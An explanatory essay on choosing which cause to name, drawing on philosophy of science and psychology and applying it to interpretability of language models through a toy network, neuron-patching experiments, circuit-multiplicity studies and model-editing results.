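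We can apply his procedure to the fact that Mary leads at all. The full description is that E works, A writes 3 and B writes 1. If we delete B, it still follows that Mary leads, and we can weaken "A writes 3" to "A writes more than 0". We could instead delete A and keep B. That gives two short explanations that both include E, one with A and the other with B. We can combine them into "E works, and A or B writes something" only if A and B work in similar enough ways.

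E, the part that Waters's test left out, stays in the explanation here because without it nothing would favour Mary, even if its signal never varies. Oxygen stays in the explanation of the fire for the same reason. To remove the oxygen, Strevens lets the speaker put it in a framework, which is a set of facts that an explanation takes for granted. The question is then why the fire started, given that there was oxygen.

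Franklin-Hall objects that neither philosopher answers the main question of why people so regularly put oxygen in the background and matches in the foreground. Waters relies on a population and Strevens on a framework, so if a case seems not to fit, a defender can always say that the speaker had some other population or framework in mind. She thinks this makes the accounts too hard to refute.

### The most stability for the least detail

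Her alternative, which she calls causal economy, is that a good explanation "costs" little and "delivers" a lot. The cost is the amount of detail, measured by how many ways the world might have been that the explanation rules out. What it delivers is a boost to the event's stability:

stability boost = stability with the cause guaranteed − ordinary stability

To measure this, we imagine many worlds slightly different from ours and count those where the event still happens. We then add the proposed cause to every world that lacks it and count again.

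Suppose there are 100 slightly different versions of a forest, and that a fire needs a dropped cigarette, dry wood and oxygen. Someone drops a cigarette in 20 of them, the wood is dry in 90, and all 100 have oxygen. If the cigarette and the state of the wood are independent, there are fires in 18.

| What we guarantee | Versions with a fire | Stability boost |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarette | 90 | 72 |
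| Dry wood | 20 | 2 |
| Oxygen | 18 | 0 |

The fire needs all three, but guaranteeing the oxygen adds nothing because it was going to be there anyway. But in a factory that pumps oxygen out to prevent fires, oxygen is the unstable condition, and if it leaks in and a fire starts, we name the oxygen as the cause.

Franklin-Hall thinks the same principle explains why biologists call sex genetic in mammals but environmental in turtles. In both, sex depends on suitable genes and a suitable environment. If a turtle egg had been a little higher or lower in the nest, its temperature would have been different and the turtle might have been the other sex. In mammals, the presence or absence of a Y chromosome is the condition that could easily have been different and that largely determines sex.

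Unlike Waters and Strevens, she doesn't need the speaker to supply a population or a framework, but she does need a set of nearby worlds, and she leaves open whether that set is objective. For example, the Mary and John prompt ends "John gave a drink to". If we change that "John" to "Mary", the right answer becomes John. If we instead change the last word to "of", the prompt no longer calls for a name. Both changes replace a single word, but counting the first kind as small makes A the part that could easily have been different, while counting the second kind as small makes it E. Causal economy therefore gives a clear answer only after somebody has decided which changes are small.

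### Causes that scientists name anyway

*Causal selection in context* tests specificity and actual difference-making against biologists' explanations, and finds that neither reliably predicts which causes biologists name. Some specific causes are not genetic. For example, wood frog tadpoles grow to different sizes depending on how many predators are around, and small increases in predators produce correspondingly small changes in size. Huntington's disease has a genetic cause that is not specific, because a person either has the mutation or doesn't.

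The hardest case for specificity is phenylketonuria, a disorder in which the body can't break down phenylalanine, a substance found in food. Symptoms get steadily worse the more phenylalanine patients eat, and doctors treat the disorder by restricting diet. Differences in the gene's mutations predict severity much less well. Diet, which also varies among patients, is therefore a more specific cause than the gene, but people still call phenylketonuria a genetic disease.

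A defender of Waters could reply that the comparison has changed. Diet explains much of the difference in severity among patients, while the gene explains why patients get ill and everyone else eats phenylalanine without harm. But the choice of population still largely determines which cause we name, and specificity doesn't tell us which comparison to make.

### Which cause people pick

Psychologists have studied how people choose when an effect needs two causes. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and Actual Causal Strength*, start from the finding that people tend to favour the abnormal one, whether it is abnormal because it rarely happens or because it breaks a rule. They propose that people imagine how things might have gone, and that they imagine normal events more often than abnormal ones. If p is how normal a cause is, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

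causal strength = (1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency

Necessity is 1 if the effect would not have happened without the cause, with everything else as it was, and 0 if it would have happened anyway. Sufficiency is the chance that the effect follows when the cause is present and everything else varies as it normally does.

Suppose oxygen is present 99% of the time and someone strikes a match 10% of the time. The fire needs both, so each has a necessity of 1.

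match = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.999

oxygen = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109

The formula also predicts that people will favour the normal cause over the abnormal one when both are present but either would have been enough. In that case necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so a cause's strength is p. Icard and colleagues found in two studies that people did rate an abnormal cause as less of a cause in this situation. This is good evidence for the formula, because a general habit of picking out whatever is unusual would have produced the opposite result.

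When the causes are people, the preference for naming the unusual one may come partly from what each person knew. Kirfel and Lagnado (2021), in *Causal Judgments About Atypical Actions Are Influenced by Agents' Epistemic States*, ran four experiments in which two people together bring about an outcome, one by acting as they often have before and the other by acting unusually. In the first experiment, participants judged the person acting unusually to be more of a cause, but they also thought this person was better able to foresee the result, because the other's behaviour was easy to predict. In the second, the person acting unusually was no better able to foresee the result, and participants no longer saw a difference between the two as causes.

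Foresight can't explain why we name the match, because a match has none. The results are a reason for caution in applying studies of human agents to physical causes or to attention heads. If the formula carries over, people who learn that an answer needed both E and A will tend to name A when E is always on. That would describe how readers choose a cause, but it wouldn't show that A is the right part to name for a particular purpose.

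### Different prompts, different parts

Waters's test is the easiest of these to apply to components, because a researcher can simply record what varies. Suppose that E is on only when a prompt calls for a name. The same network then gives these results on three sets of prompts:

| Set of prompts | Scores | Part to name |
|---|---|---|
| All call for a name; Mary is right in half and John in half | 4 or −4 | A, and to a lesser extent B |
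| Mary is always the name on offer; half call for a name | 4 or 0 | E |
| All call for a name; Mary is always right | 4 | None |

In the first set, A's output accounts for 6 of the 8 points between the two scores and B's for the other 2. In the second, A and B vary only because E does, so the difference begins with E. In the third, nothing varies, so the test identifies no cause. A researcher who used only the first set might describe A as the cause of Mary's lead and never mention E. Another who used only the second might name E and never mention A, though neither would have made an experimental mistake.

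The right set of causes to name depends on what somebody wants to do. An engineer who wants to stop the network from outputting names should look at E, because removing it takes away all 4 points and nothing makes up for the loss. If she wants the network to output John instead of Mary, changing E won't help, because E has the same effect whichever name is right. She needs to change A, and perhaps B as well.

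An auditor might have a file of past answers and want to know why the model output Mary in one case and John in another. The cases in the file are his population, and he should name whatever differed between them, which is A if every prompt called for a name. A theorist who wants to explain how the network produces names at all has to include E, even if it was the same in every prompt she has seen. She should also include B, because it explains why Mary still leads when A is missing.

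Franklin-Hall discusses a similar case from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. An angry driver speeds along a wet road, loses control and hits a barn. A policeman blames the speed, a psychologist blames the anger and an engineer blames the wet road. In her view, the complete explanation includes all three factors, because no single one made the crash close to inevitable, and each person gives the part that suits their job. They would contradict each other only if one of them said the other factors made no difference.

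### Whether this makes causes subjective

*Causal selection in context* describes the philosopher Lauren Ross's view that choosing which cause to name has two steps. People's aims determine which feature of a cause they care about, such as how much control it gives them. Once they have an aim, the facts determine which cause has that feature. On this view, the part of a model to name can depend on who is asking without causal claims about models being just matters of opinion. Northcott similarly concedes to Waters that the facts settle which causes made an actual difference in a given population.

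The network is an example of this. The engineer, the auditor and the theorist can all agree that removing E produces a 4-point drop, that removing A produces a 1-point drop, and that E never varied in the auditor's file. Anyone who asks the auditor's question about the auditor's prompts should get the auditor's answer. Mill may still be right that nothing makes A *the* cause regardless of the question, but an answer to a particular question can still be wrong.

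*Causal selection in context* argues that Ross separates the two steps too neatly. Scientists set their aims partly according to which causes their methods can find, so the causes that earlier researchers singled out influence the questions that later researchers ask. Philosophers who look for a pattern in celebrated explanations are therefore working from a biased sample. Interpretability may well have the same problem. Researchers have convenient tools for patching attention heads, so they tend to ask questions they can answer with a list of attention heads. This doesn't change how removing A affects the score, but it does mean that a part's rarity in published explanations is only weak evidence that models can do without it.

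## Stating and testing a claim that a component is responsible

The auditor in the last section could truthfully report that A was responsible for the network choosing Mary. An engineer who read that report and disabled A would find Mary still 3 points ahead. The report would not be false, but it would leave out most of what she needed to know. A complete claim has six parts:

| What to specify | "A is responsible for Mary", completed |
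|---|---|
| Components | A alone |
| Output | The logit for Mary minus the logit for John |
| Inputs | Prompts that call for a name and where Mary is right |
| Baseline | Zero |
| Held fixed | Nothing, so B can respond |
| Kind of claim | Difference |

The full claim is that, on prompts where the correct answer is the name Mary, setting A's output to zero and letting B respond lowers Mary's lead over John by 1 point. Changing one of these choices can change the number. The drop grows to 3 points if we hold B at its normal output, and to 6 if we also replace A's output with its output on a matched prompt where John is correct, instead of with zero.

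Other kinds of claim need different wording. A claim about contribution would be that A wrote 3 of the 4 points in the normal run, which requires no second run. Claims about necessity and sufficiency also need a threshold, because they have yes-or-no answers. A is necessary for Mary to lead by more than 3 points, but not for her to lead at all. A's normal output is sufficient for a lead of 3 when every other output is zero.

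### Claims that go further than the evidence

A researcher who has only recorded a component's activity hasn't replaced anything, so she can't fill in the rows for the baseline or for what was held fixed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should match their claims to one of three levels of evidence, taken from Judea Pearl.

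Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. At the lowest level, a researcher finds that certain activations predict refusals, which doesn't show that the model uses them to refuse. At the middle level, she changes the activations and the model refuses more or less often, at least on the prompts she tried. At the top level, she asks which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that tricked it into complying.

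Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which language models rated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. About half of the claims (53.5%) had wording that could be read as stronger than the method supports. A typical example is reporting that a patching experiment found "the circuit", which suggests that there is only one. The figure is rough, because the raters agreed only moderately about how strong each claim was, and the model that produced it gave 41.9% when it rated the same claims through an automated procedure. The result concerns only how people word their findings, so Joshi and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

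Joshi and colleagues place necessity at the top level because it concerns what a particular run would have produced without the component, and they consider claims at that level largely unverifiable without further supervision. This seems too pessimistic about components. A researcher can run the same prompt twice, changing only one component's output, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Comparing the two runs doesn't show which other components she should have held fixed, and Joshi and colleagues rightly insist that she specify this. Their pessimism fits claims about concepts better. To find out what a model would have written if it had not represented honesty, a researcher would first have to know which numbers represent honesty and nothing else.

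### From Scar to Simba

Even a claim with all six parts filled in can mislead if the researcher has not ruled out other explanations of the result. In a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answered "Simba" when researchers removed a group of 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers made little difference. Yavuz still wanted to know how many of the neurons in such a group are needed, and whether other neurons could do the same.

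Yavuz could not run a model that large, so he made a similar test for three small ones. Each question requires two facts. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to identify the main character as Simba, which Yavuz calls the bridge, and then identify Scar as the killer of Simba's father. He wrote 20 such chains. The models got nearly all the separate facts right but combined them correctly in only 11 or 12 of the 20 chains, and their most common mistake was to give the bridge as the answer. He kept the chains that a model got right with the correct answer's logit at least 1 higher than the bridge's.

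For each chain, he ran the model on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and copied the activations of 12 neurons from that run into the run on the full question. He chose the 12 separately for each chain and model, mostly by how much each one seemed to lower Scar's lead over Simba on its own. He tested all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of the 12, including the empty one.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
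|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Bridge gets the higher logit after patching all 12 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Written answer begins with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Bridge gets the higher logit after patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that is enough, *Lion King* chain | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Smallest subset that is enough, range over chains | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Chains with two separate subsets that are each enough | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

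The last two rows leave out chains where patching all 12 neurons did not put the bridge ahead. The count of written answers is slightly lower than the count by logits, partly because replies like "Albert Einstein was born" name the bridge, Einstein, but don't begin with it.

### Random groups and values from other questions

The easiest test is to intervene on the same number of components chosen at random from the same layers. If this changes the output as much as intervening on the chosen group does, the researcher has learned only that the model is sensitive to damage. The neurons in the two-fact study passed this test, but Yavuz drew only one random group for each question, so he could not tell how much the effects of random groups vary.

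Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared each of their circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit did better than all 100. A circuit that was no better than a random set would beat all 100 about once in 101 attempts. However, they didn't require the random connections to form a path from the prompt to the answer, and a set without such a path is easy to beat. A random set is a fairer comparison when it resembles the chosen one in everything except the property the researcher cares about.

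A group of neurons can outperform random neurons and still have nothing to do with the content of the answer. This was true of Yavuz's capital-city neurons, which failed the test with values from other questions because the answer barely changed. In the two-fact study, the danger is instead that values from any other question would disrupt the answer as much as values from the matching question.

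Yavuz found that some of the effect was disruption of this kind. Copying values from the matching simpler question typically lowered the right answer's lead over the bridge by 152% to 189%, depending on the model. A drop of more than 100% puts the bridge ahead. Copying values from a different chain lowered the lead by 85% to 92%, so roughly half of the effect did not require the right bridge. The matching values did more than disrupt, since they typically raised the bridge's logit by 4.1 while lowering the answer's by 3.7. When Yavuz instead zeroed a group of neurons chosen for zeroing, the answer's logit fell by 5.4 and the bridge's rose by only 2.7. On a question about the birthplace of the Mona Lisa's painter, where the right answer was Italy and the bridge was Leonardo, zeroing made Qwen answer "France". Patching these neurons therefore pushes the model towards Simba, but it would be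 an exaggeration to call them the neurons that store "Simba", and Yavuz doesn't claim that they encode only the bridge.

### Smaller groups and separate ones

A claim that a group of components is responsible can also fail if part of the group would have been enough. In the small network, removing E, A and B together makes Mary's lead vanish, so someone might report that the three are jointly responsible. That is true of the experiment, but the explanation names more components than it needs, because removing E alone has the same effect, and so does removing just A and B. These two minimal sets have no component in common.

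Yavuz found similar results in real models. Four of 12 neurons were enough to change Scar to Simba in Qwen, and in several chains a single neuron was enough to put the bridge ahead. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group worked, he found two separate subsets that would each have worked alone. Anyone who found only one could have presented it as the explanation.

These counts depend on how close the model originally was to giving the other answer. The patched neurons' combined effect is only somewhat less than the sum of their separate effects, so a few of them can overturn a small lead. In 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, separate subsets of the neurons were each enough to overturn it. The same was true in only 4 of the 13 cases with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after looking at some of the data, so this pattern needs confirming, but it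 makes sense arithmetically. A report that a few neurons changed an answer should therefore include the size of the original lead.

The study has other limits. Yavuz looked for alternatives only among the 12 neurons he had already chosen, so where he found no separate subsets, there could still be some elsewhere in the model. His method of choosing neurons favours those with strong individual effects and may miss neurons that matter only in combination. He again intervened only at the last token, and his measurements in these models could be off by as much as half a logit. He also identified the separate subsets from logits, without checking what the model would write. For the *Lion King* chain in Qwen, he did check four subsets of four neurons each, and all of them made the model write "Simba", but these subsets were not separate, because they all included the same two neurons.

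### Many circuits for one behaviour

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts how many explanations pass a test when every candidate is tried, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

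Each circuit could also have many interpretations. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any output above 0.5 as "on", but AND if we count only outputs above 1.5. Méloux and colleagues went through each circuit neuron by neuron and found an average of 536 consistent ways to describe it as a series of logic gates.

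As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by this method rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate.

The test was fairly lenient, since a circuit only had to give the right outputs on its own. Some of the 85 circuits might fail if the researcher also had to show that the full network relies on them. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently from toy networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

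Makou and colleagues found that it persists in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, at least for circuits. In their main task, copying, a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixture. They then used an automated method to remove connections that barely affected the output, which gave them 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

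In the largest model, two circuits from different bands had only 37% of their combined connections in common, on average, but two circuits from the same band had only 38% in common. Most of the difference between circuits therefore came from running the extraction again on a fresh sample. A researcher who extracted one circuit using rare words and another using common words might mistake this difference for evidence that the model copies them by different mechanisms.

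The differences also had little effect on what the circuits did. When Makou and colleagues started with the connections found in every band and added those found in only one, performance on the other bands improved 81% to 97% as much as it did on that one band. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow either of two rules that used different components, and the tests detected the difference. They did not look for specialisation at particular token positions or inside a single component, so rare and common words could still differ there.

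They also found that the way some researchers score circuits inflated the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. These researchers keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, even if the circuit includes only one of them. A claim about connections therefore needs a test that keeps only those connections.

Between them, the two studies show that different circuits can do the same thing and that one circuit can fit several descriptions. A difference in wiring therefore isn't enough to show a difference in mechanism, and finding a circuit doesn't establish what it computes. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose comparing mechanisms without describing them. They make variants of a model by changing only parts outside its known circuit, then test whether the model's internal states resemble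 those of its own variants more than those of another model. On the Mary and John task, the average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, where 1 means the test can't distinguish the two models. Within the two families, the averages were 0.73 and 0.92. The method could help determine whether two circuits use different mechanisms, but it starts from a known circuit, so mistakes in that circuit can affect the result.

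### Rephrased questions and new ones

If a group of components explains how a model answers a question, it should have a similar effect on a rephrased version of the question. Yavuz tested the neurons he had chosen on rephrased versions of each chain. The subsets that had large effects on the original wording also had large effects on the new wording, with correlations of 0.97 or 0.98 between the two rankings.

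Testing on new questions shows how general the claim is. When Yavuz tested one chain's neurons on a second chain, copying values from the second chain's own simpler question, the right answer's lead typically fell by only 9% to 18%. This would refute a claim to have found the neurons that models use for two-step questions in general, but it is consistent with a claim about one chain. Success on new questions supports a claim about content only if the group has also passed the test with values from other questions. The capital-city neurons did not pass that test.

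A circuit can also do worse on new inputs for reasons unrelated to mechanism. In the largest of Makou and colleagues' models, circuits extracted using common words got 72% of answers right on rare words, while those extracted using rare words got 92% right on common ones. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained many of the common-word circuits' connections. Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to this difference in size rather than to specialisation. In four of five models, the gap reversed on a grammar task where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger.

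### Damage to other tasks

Removing a component that many tasks rely on will change the answer to almost any question. That is one possible reading of Li and Subramani's finding that zeroing another task's circuit did about as much harm as zeroing the task's own. To measure this kind of damage, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, in the paper that introduced JuntaLearner, propose two scores:

kill = (Y(normal run) − Y(circuit altered)) / (Y(normal run) − Y(all candidates altered))

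net = min(1, kill) − average over other tasks of max(0, kill on that task)

Kill is the effect of removing a circuit as a fraction of the effect of altering every candidate component. Net is Kill minus the average harm to the model's other tasks. The cap at 1 prevents a circuit from scoring higher for doing more harm than altering every candidate component would. The floor at 0 prevents an improvement on one task from offsetting damage to another.

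The small network loses 4 points when all three components are altered and also loses 4 when only E is removed, so E's kill score is 4/4 = 1. A's kill score is 1/4, and the score for removing A and B together is 1. Suppose the network also performs two other tasks, and that E is essential for one of them, naming cities, but plays no part in the other, while A and B play no part in either. E's kill scores on these tasks are then 1 and 0, which average 0.5, so its net score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The net score for A and B together is 1. To stop the network from choosing Mary without harming the other tasks, it is therefore better to remove A and B than E, although removing E alone would also stop it.

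A method can score high on kill and still choose heads whose removal does a lot of damage to other tasks. In Qwen3-1.7B, one gradient-based method was about as good as the best methods on kill in four of five tasks, but its net score was negative in three. By this measure, removing the heads it chose harmed the other tasks more than the one it was supposed to explain. The method repeatedly ranked the same heads near the top for different tasks.

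The weakness of net is that it depends on which other tasks the researcher includes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used three or four for each model. With four, if removing a circuit completely destroyed performance on one task and left the rest unchanged, the circuit's net score would fall by only 0.25. Damage to anything outside the list would not count. It is therefore worth reporting the harm to each task as well as the average.

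### Whether finding the cause shows where to edit

People often want to locate a fact in a model in order to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing the location helps. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and 652 facts that it already stated correctly, such as the city where the Space Needle stands.

To locate each fact, they used a kind of restoration experiment called causal tracing. They scrambled the name of the subject, restored the normal activations of a few neighbouring MLP layers, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back:

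tracing effect = (p(restored) − p(scrambled)) / (p(normal) − p(scrambled))

For the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 normally and 0.001 with the name scrambled. If restoring some layers brought it back to 0.462, those layers' tracing effect would be 0.5. They then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of a single MLP layer. They compared how well the edit at each layer worked with the tracing effect at that layer.

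The tracing effect at a layer was almost unrelated to how well editing that layer worked. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that people usually edit, but editing the usual layers still worked.

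This result is a little less striking because ROME's success rate left little variation for tracing to explain. It averaged 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues report the same result for other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. They also designed a version of the task that closely resembles tracing, in which the edit has to restore the right answer when the subject is scrambled. Tracing did help predict success on this version, but the choice of layer predicted it much better.

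In the small network, for example, we could make the model choose John by overwriting B's output with −10. A would still write 3, so the score would be −7, a large lead for John, even though B had supplied only 1 of Mary's 4 points. An edit can succeed at any place with enough influence on the output, whether or not that place contributed much to the original output. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a fact was stored where somebody edited it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines this inference from editing to storage.

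People also want an edit to do more than change one answer. If an edit changes the country that Paris is in, the model should give the new answer when the question is rephrased and still place Marseille in France. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier findings that edits can revert on paraphrases and that several edits don't combine reliably. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add that the circuit that best recovers a behaviour need not be the best one to remove, because other components can act as backups. Someone planning an edit can treat a located cause as one candidate place to edit, but should also try places that the search passed over and compare the edits on rephrased prompts and related facts.
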